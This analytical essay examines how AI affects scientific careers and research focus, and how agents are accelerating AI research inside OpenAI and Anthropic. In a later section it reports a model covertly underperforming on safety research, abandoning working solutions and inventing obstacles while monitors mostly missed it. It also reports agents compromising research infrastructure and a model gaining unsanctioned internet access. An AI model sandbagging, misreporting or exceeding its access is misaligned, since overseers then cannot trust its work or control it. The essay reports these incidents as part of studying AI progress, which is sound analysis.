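*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) provides the most striking figures on careers. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75 percent) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Most of this AI was machine learning for analysing data, since chatbots arrived only at the end of the period.

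| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers a year, AI users against others | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations a year, AI users against others | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a junior scientist leads a project | 7.33 years with AI, 8.70 without (1.37 years earlier) |
| Range of topics, AI papers against others | 4.63% smaller |
| Follow-on engagement, AI papers against others | 22% lower |

Follow-on engagement is how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. Hao and colleagues count a paper's last author as the project leader.

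AI need not have caused the career gap. A laboratory with plenty of money, data and staff will publish more than others and probably also adopt AI sooner. The team also counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user, and people with more papers have more chances to have one. If AI papers were scattered among researchers at random, someone with five papers would have a 4 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 50 papers a 31 percent chance. AI users would then look much more productive even if AI did nothing for them.

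Hao and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never did but had started out similarly. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61 percent more papers a year and received 24.45 percent more citations. Matching therefore shrinks the gap in papers from 202 percent to less than 10 percent. Even this may be too large, because people who publish little are more likely to go a whole career without an AI paper. The team concludes in the supplement that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but acknowledges in the main text that it can't fully establish cause and effect.

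An extra 10 percent could still decide a close competition for a job. Researchers also respond to the advantage they believe AI gives, which may be much larger. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Requarth (2026) describes the finding as "scientists who adopt AI tools publish three times more papers". A postdoc who reads that will feel more pressure than the matched comparison justifies.

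Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues (2026) surveyed 457 software engineering researchers in 2025 for *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering*. Many reported pressure to adopt generative AI and to align their research with it. Software engineering researchers work close to AI, so researchers in other fields may feel less of this pressure.

### The price of coming second

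Scientists also overestimate what they lose when a rival publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which teams had independently worked out the same protein structure. They could identify these races because structural biologists upload their results to a shared database before publication, and the results stay hidden for a few months.

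The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners and were 2.6 percent less likely to be published. The loser got 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-take-all. Citations to the losers' later work fell by 34 percent for beginners and 16 percent for veterans. But the 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent.

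Competition for priority can therefore put strong pressure on researchers even where the real penalty is moderate. It also makes them less careful. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Race to the Bottom* that teams finished the most promising protein structures more than two months faster than the least promising ones, but at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The relationship was weaker among publicly funded groups whose mission was to map a wide variety of structures and who cared less about publishing first. If AI researchers behave the same way, competition will weaken sensible caution about unchecked output as well as mere habit.

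### The pull of data-rich topics

Competition can also change what people study. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't from each field, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for the papers that used AI. Science as a whole could hardly have narrowed by that much, because fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI.

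The fall in engagement means that AI papers tend to attract people who work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. Ten papers that cite the same work form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in 9 of those pairs, a 22 percent reduction would leave about 7 such pairs.

Data seem to explain much of the crowding. Across 1,883 topics, AI use was hardly related to a topic's earlier impact or to funders' priorities, but it was more common where papers mentioned data more often. The correlation rose from 0.24 in the early machine learning era to 0.43 since 2023. AI papers probably mention datasets more than other papers do, which may account for part of this correlation.

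Suppose a biologist can study either gene sequences, which have a huge public archive, or a soil fungus that hardly anyone has measured. Without AI, she would write two papers a year on either. With AI, she could write four on the sequences but still only two on the fungus. If her next job depends on how many papers she writes, she will drop the fungus. The lack of data will still prevent AI from helping with the fungus, but it will no longer hold anyone up because nobody will be studying it.

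Moves between topics can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a field has 100 researchers working on sequences, 60 percent of whom use AI, and 100 working on fungi, 10 percent of whom do. Adoption across the field is 35 percent. If 50 people move from fungi to sequences and adopt AI at the same rate as others there, adoption across the field rises to 47.5 percent, although AI has become no easier to use on either topic.

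Grant proposals show a similar shift towards familiar work. Qian and colleagues found that when the same investigators used more AI, their proposals were more like those the agency had funded the year before. Changes in wording alone don't explain this, because rewriting abstracts from 2021 with a language model hardly changed how distinctive they were.

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, July 2026) points the other way. The study followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average number of fields in which they published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16 percent above the earlier trend. Scientists whose writing showed strong signs of AI assistance published across a broader range of fields than matched scientists whose writing showed few. This was already true before 2023,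 so AI can't have caused the whole difference, but the gap then widened.

Individual researchers can work on a wider range of topics while their field narrows. If every biologist adds gene sequences to her old topic, each covers more topics, but the field as a whole concentrates more on sequences. That can't be the full explanation, though, since Zheng and colleagues also found papers in major fields spreading more evenly across topics.

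The studies probably disagree because they measure different uses of AI. Hao and colleagues count papers with an AI method in the title or abstract, and such methods usually need a lot of data. Zheng and colleagues look for AI-assisted writing, and a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar field's vocabulary to a researcher who has no dataset. Competition therefore seems likely to narrow research when people use AI to analyse data, but may broaden it when they use AI to read and write.

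### Where competition leaves frictions standing

If employers and funders reward the number of papers, competition can spread AI without speeding up discovery. Requarth argues that they mostly do reward numbers, and that this already favours safe projects with quick results. If every soil bacteria laboratory used an agent to turn one set of measurements into two papers instead of one, adoption would reach 100 percent, but the laboratories' ranking would stay the same and the extra papers would add no knowledge about bacteria.

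The extra papers also make checking harder. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if each researcher writes k times as many plausible papers and the supply of reviewers stays fixed, the effort available to check each paper falls to about 1/k. In the model in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), a field can then get stuck in a state where authors write whatever gets accepted and overloaded reviewers check less, which rewards writing for acceptance even more. The same field could instead have settled into careful work and careful reviewing. Moving it to that state takes enough audits or rewards for reviewers, and more competition between authors doesn't help.

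Too much AI can make a field's conclusions worse. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models a field in which AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike, so averaging the studies cancels out fewer mistakes. In the model, the best mix includes some human work, particularly in mature fields that already have plenty of studies. A researcher competing for a job has little reason to stop at that mix, because she gets the credit for her extra papers while the shared errors harm the whole field.

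Competition between journals can also strengthen a friction. A journal that prints false results may lose readers and good authors to its rivals, so it has a reason to demand disclosure, data and a person who can answer questions. Journals can also reduce the pressure on authors to publish first. Hill and Stein mention that some have begun to consider scooped papers submitted within a grace period.

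Legal liability doesn't fall just because a rival takes the risk. Suppose a hospital could save $1 million by letting an agent analyse its trial data, but this would raise the chance of a $100 million lawsuit by 2 percentage points. That adds $2 million to the expected loss, so the hospital does better without the agent, even if a rival hospital uses one. This could change if courts began to treat such use as normal practice.

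Tenure, a permanent academic post, protects people from much of the pressure. If Ana already had a permanent post and valued the new one at only 2 points, she would gain 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points from using AI, less than the 2 points she would lose. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) provides some evidence that less secure researchers respond more, although scientists in those countries also have more to gain from help with English.

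A randomised trial gives firmer evidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sent AI feedback to the researchers who wrote about half of 31,000 preprints. Early-career authors who received it used about 6 percent more AI in their later abstracts than those who didn't, while the effect on senior authors was too small to detect. The trial didn't measure careers or total output, so it doesn't show whether the feedback helped anyone get ahead.

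Pressure is also weak where researchers have few rivals. A linguist who is the only person recording a dialect can't be scooped, though she still competes with other linguists for jobs. Even in structural biology, which is known for secrecy and rivalry, only 5 percent of projects were in a late-stage race.

Old habits can also persist within teams. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) analyzed the contribution statements of 117,211 PLOS ONE papers. After ChatGPT came out, fewer people shared each task and each person did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before, while established teams changed much less. If AI caused this, some frictions will fade only as old teams break up and new ones form.

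### Universities and drug companies

A drug company profits from drugs that work, especially patented ones, and gains little from publishing more papers. A patent rewards the first inventor more exclusively than citations do. The company therefore has more reason than a university laboratory to adopt AI that finds better drugs, and less reason to adopt AI that only produces more text.

But commercial competition doesn't always remove frictions quickly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, three years after ChatGPT's release. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60 percent. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. These figures show that having competitors isn't enough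 to make most firms adopt AI within three years, but they are weak evidence about drug companies because they cover firms of all kinds, many of which do no research.

Universities are not always behind companies. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that most AI models for science come from academic and government institutions, while companies dominate general-purpose AI. Drug companies may keep their own models secret, so the count could understate their share.

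Competition does most to remove a friction when a company can gain by removing it on its own. Suppose again that a drug takes four years to discover and eight more to test and approve. A company that uses AI to cut discovery to one year can reach patients three years before its rivals, so they have to adopt AI too. None of them can skip the trials, because regulators won't let them sell the drug without approval. Once they have all adopted AI, a new drug takes nine years instead of twelve.

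## AI research inside AI companies

AI companies can use a better training method as soon as they find it, without publishing anything, whereas drug companies have to wait for trials however fast they discover drugs. Most of the other obstacles that delay AI in other fields are also weak inside AI companies.

Researchers at AI companies use every new model before anyone outside can buy it. The Rundown AI points out that this early access, together with large computing budgets, gives them time to build their work around the model. The work is mostly software, so an agent can do it on machines the company already owns. A computer can score many of the results, for example by testing how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Each company also has a few close rivals with similar products, so a slow adopter would soon notice that it was falling behind.

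Researchers in these companies took up agents very quickly. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used them only modestly. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, median use was more than $600 a day at the prices outside customers pay, and use was growing faster among researchers than in the company's other teams. By October the median was $2,400 a day. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000.

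Even outside the AI companies, many programmers no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, tried to repeat a randomised trial in which developers did some tasks with AI and some without. So many developers refused to work without AI that METR considers the resulting data only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds up their work.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

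With so little friction, the pace depends mostly on how much of the research AI can do. Patel argued in November that AI research suits agents even better than mathematics does. In both fields, agents do best on well-specified problems, where they can persistently combine known ideas and check what works. But mathematicians also want new concepts, and they value the invention of group theory more than the proof of any single conjecture. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use one that nobody understands. The kind of long search that gives mathematicians proofs they don't yet understand would therefore be enormously valuable to AI companies.

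Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most of today's language models. Many researchers had already seen that attention, a way for a network to relate distant parts of a text, could make training easier to run in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An agent that had read every paper and kept trying combinations of known ideas might have done so. But the right combination is easy to see in hindsight, and the example leaves out equally plausible ones that would have failed.

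In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers the best objection, Cindy Wu's argument that someone has to define a score before agents can improve it. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Suppose a company wants better legal advice and rewards its agents for answers that resemble those lawyers rated highly in the past. The agents might learn that long, confident answers score well. The score would then rise without the advice improving, and legal advice has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to reveal the problem.

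Patel replies that some measures of general ability are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters a video game it has never played, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that good methods tend to work far beyond the task they were invented for. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, but it also generates images well. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress than design did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, and AI researchers can make both improvements without expertise in other subjects.

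This is a good answer for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, where predicting text is itself the goal. It is weaker for work that people can judge only by using it. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos, so years of rising scores have left at least one large gap. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs, which will make experiments much easier. He doubts that this will make models dramatically different in nature. Patel and Lambert could both be right about the next few years if scores on well-specified tasks rise quickly and other abilities lag behind.

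### How much the companies use agents

The companies' own figures cover how long agents run, how often they succeed and how much of the work they lead. The October figures come from a report OpenAI published on 18 November, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agent workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) |
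| OpenAI: agent workdays per researcher per day | | 5.7 (October) |
| OpenAI: success without help, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: success without help, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: share of AI R&D work led by Claude | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

An agent workday is eight hours of running time. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 agent workdays as days of "research output", but the figure measures only how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug counts as much as one that finds a better way to train models in the same time.

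The success rates are a better guide to automation, and a modest rise in them can save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed. At March's success rate of 23 percent, she needs 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours on average, so she saves about 11 minutes. At October's 46 percent, she needs 2.1 hours and saves 53 minutes, almost five times as much, although the success rate only doubled. If checking took an hour, delegating the task in March would have taken her longer on average than doing it herself.

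These rates are OpenAI's estimates, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If researchers had learned which tasks to give an agent, the rate would have risen even without better agents.

Anthropic says Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The company weights tasks by the time people would spend on them. Claude produces some of the ratings, so the 26 percent depends partly on its assessment of its own work. That figure is still far below Claude's share of the code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Forecasters who treated the share of code as the share of research would greatly overestimate automation.

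OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. For a team of ten, that means six people with agents would be worth at least ten without, so each would have to get about 1.7 times as much done. Nobody actually had to give up a colleague, so the answers are weaker evidence than real choices would be, but respondents did have to weigh AI against something valuable.

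### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

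The main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

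AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower. It covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely performance on these tasks tracks broader ability. Some of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

The factor of two compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas acceleration compares it with the pace Anthropic would have now without AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the old rate. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so the acceleration is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. If the pace is 1.4 times the old one, which is METR's other estimate, the acceleration is only about 1.3.

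The evidence for the speed-up is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but thinks other factors contributed to it in late 2025. People can also speed up progress by inventing something new. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities on three of its four measures, and it seemed to come from reasoning models.

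Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other AI developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing it might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it.

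METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude for the work, and it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

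METR still published conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

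That threshold is met when research moves at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to it, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic at first said in its stock-market filing only that it might soon do so. In the amended filing of 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

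The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Eight times the code

OpenAI's agents ran eleven times as long as before, and Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code, but METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, shows how such figures can be consistent. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Let M be that factor and β the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If AI helps with nothing else, each researcher's total output grows by

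U = M^β

If coding took up half the time, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. More code has diminishing returns without more thinking, writing and discussion to match it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which

speed of R&D = U^0.55 × C^0.45

Here C is the growth in computing power relative to what the company would otherwise have. If C is 1, a U of 2.8 makes R&D only 1.8 times as fast. To double the speed of R&D, each researcher would need to produce 3.5 times as much.

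Some of the extra code may also be padding. In an early METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the true factor could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 changes the chain as follows:

| Factor of increase | All code equally useful | AI code 1.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 2.1 |
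| Speed of R&D, same computing power | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Kwa's model allows a larger speed-up than Amdahl's law, which would cap it at 2 if AI helped with only half the work. In Kwa's model, researchers can replace some of the other half with code, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of arguing about which one to run. Kwa argues that they must be doing this, because total code could at most double if coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions.

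That argument holds only if the code is useful. Kwa's examples of barely useful code at METR include a web page for watching agents run and a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks. If much of Anthropic's code is like this, an eightfold increase in code is weak evidence of faster research. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents raised output per researcher by a factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

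Cotra works backwards from METR's result and arrives at a much larger effect on researchers. Suppose half of the progress in model capabilities used to come from training with more computing power and half from researchers finding better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive.

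Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9, then suggests about 10 because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. However, METR (2026) had judged in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

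Kwa's estimate covers only coding in the spring, and Cotra's covers all the work in the autumn, so they needn't contradict each other. But Cotra's estimate starts from METR's doubling, so it isn't independent evidence of a large speed-up. If we use 1.4 instead of 2 in the same calculation, methods need to arrive 1.8 times as fast and labour needs to be only about 3.2 times as productive.

### What still slows the work

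Computing power limits how many experiments AI researchers can run, somewhat as incubators do in biology. Suppose a company can run 100 large tests a year. Its researchers have 1,000 ideas, of which 1 percent are good, and a small-scale test passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the bad ones. About 58 ideas pass, and the company tests them all at full scale and finds 8 good ones. If AI agents raise the number of ideas to 10,000, of the same quality, about 575 pass, but the company can still test only 100 of them and finds about 14 good ones. Ten times as many ideas produce about 1.7 times as many improvements. A more accurate small-scale test would help much more than another 10,000 ideas.

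OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power than before, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

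Human review also takes time. At 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, agents work about 46 hours a day for each researcher. Checking each of those hours for ten minutes would take more than seven and a half hours, so researchers must be checking much less than that or leaving a lot of output unused. In OpenAI's September figures, people still stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Some steps are quicker to supervise. Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer only whether to deploy the fix.

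Agents have also eased people's workloads. OpenAI's support teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

Poor judgement is hard to fix by adding more agents. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, says in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times more productive, because work gets stuck where the model has worse judgement or can't check itself.

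This limit may be changing. OpenAI's interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas. At Anthropic, METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers there saw "signs of life".

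Success also depends on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August, either because researchers didn't trust them with it or because it took few words.

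Automation can also be uneven because a model performs worse on some research than its skill allows. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes tests with matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the tasks as capabilities research, but about 10 percent when it presented them as safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

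The drop was associated with the model's expressed ethical doubts. Some safety research involves unpleasant tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. Instead, it did poor work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

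For safety researchers, an agent that quietly does a bad job is worse than one that reports it can't do the task. A person can take over after a reported failure, but unnoticed bad work may lead researchers to conclude that a promising safety method doesn't work. They would have to check more of the agent's output than their colleagues in capabilities research do, even for identical code. Companies could therefore automate capabilities research before safety research.

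### Pauses and waiting periods

Some delays in AI R&D are deliberate. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it needed for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while some other research continued.

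OpenAI's figures show how easily a company can work around a restriction on one model. On 7 August, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. Computing power for other models rose by 17 percent, making up for about 85 percent of that fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

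According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a second, broader pause stopped training and evaluation of the company's most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI then resumed frontier training without live internet access.

Many people in the industry want slower progress than competition alone would produce. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher,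 wants to go further and pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Such a wait would delay the next model by less than its full length, because the older model could keep working in the meantime. If research runs at speed v₁ with the old model and v₂ with the new one, a wait of W days delays the next model by

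W × (1 − v₁/v₂)

Suppose the wait is 75 days and the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the new model raises that speedup to 2 times, the delay is about 19 days, and if it raises it to 4 times, the delay is about 47 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when the new model speeds up research most. Its supporters want this effect, but a company would also gain most by breaking the rule in that case.

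### Whether rivals can hold back together

AI companies are in a similar position to Ana and Ben, the two candidates for one post. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing whatever the others do. Rivals' public statements are consistent with this. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. They give up little by supporting a slowdown until one of them has to stop first.

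OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop briefly on its own despite strong competition. Both followed incidents in its own systems, neither lasted more than about two weeks, and at least in August, OpenAI put most of the affected computing power to other uses. It also had selfish reasons to pause, since agents that compromise its infrastructure can damage its research. Controls that protect the company itself will probably last, but a pause of several months for everyone else's benefit is much less likely to last if rivals keep training.

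An agreement between companies could solve this problem but may be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. The AP story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint commitments.

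A law would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves. It would also stop a company from gaining an advantage by being the last to slow down. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is in the next few years, but agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

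Without a law, competition will probably keep pauses after accidents brief. A binding waiting period could last if inspectors can find out which models a company uses in its research. Outsiders couldn't tell that from the company's products.

### AI researchers at universities

University AI researchers use many of the same tools as company researchers and can measure their results just as well, but they get new models only after release. They also need publications for their careers, so conference reviews and arXiv's cap on submissions still affect them.

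University groups also have much less money for agents and experiments. At $2,400 a day and 250 working days a year, the median OpenAI researcher uses $600,000 worth of agents a year. A university group of ten would have to pay $6 million a year at list prices for the same use per person, not counting the cost of large experiments. OpenAI does not disclose its actual costs, which may be much lower.

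This gap may widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and no relation of Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the two companies can outbid everyone else for computing power because they make more money from it. If he is right, each price increase would hurt universities more than the companies that caused it.

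Agents can supply engineering skills that universities struggle to pay for. Lambert expects that in software, good ideas will become much more valuable relative to good execution. A professor who has an idea for a new training method but no team of engineers could use agents to test it on a small model within days. Agents may speed up small-scale academic work a great deal, but academics will still be unable to run the experiments used to decide what goes into the largest models.

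Papers are a poor guide to the field because company researchers don't have to publish. Released models can also be misleading. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The faster pace looked sustained only when the scores of unreleased models, which METR obtained from Anthropic, were included.

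## Turning the evidence into forecasts

Three inputs are enough for a rough forecast of how much AI will accelerate a field:

1. the date when AI can reliably do the field's main tasks;
2. S, how many times as many results a research group produces once it uses AI fully;
3. A(t), the share of the field's work that such groups do in year t, which will probably follow some kind of S-curve.

Until the first date, S stays close to 1 and it hardly matters who has adopted AI. After it, suppose a field would produce 100 results a year without AI. The groups that use AI fully would have produced 100 × A of these and now produce S times as many, while the other groups produce what they did before. So

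acceleration = (1 − A) + A × S = 1 + A(S − 1)

This differs from Amdahl's law, where a slow step holds up the rest of a project. Research groups work side by side, so a slow laboratory doesn't hold up a fast one.

S has to measure results per year, not the time one project takes. The soil bacteria laboratory finished each project 1.3 times as fast with an agent, but its incubators were always full, so it produced no more results per year and its S was 1.

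### The same friction in two fields

Amdahl's law gave an S of 3.6 when AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, and 1.4 when it does only 30 percent. With these illustrative values, the acceleration of the whole field is:

| | A = 0.2 | A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 3.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| S = 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

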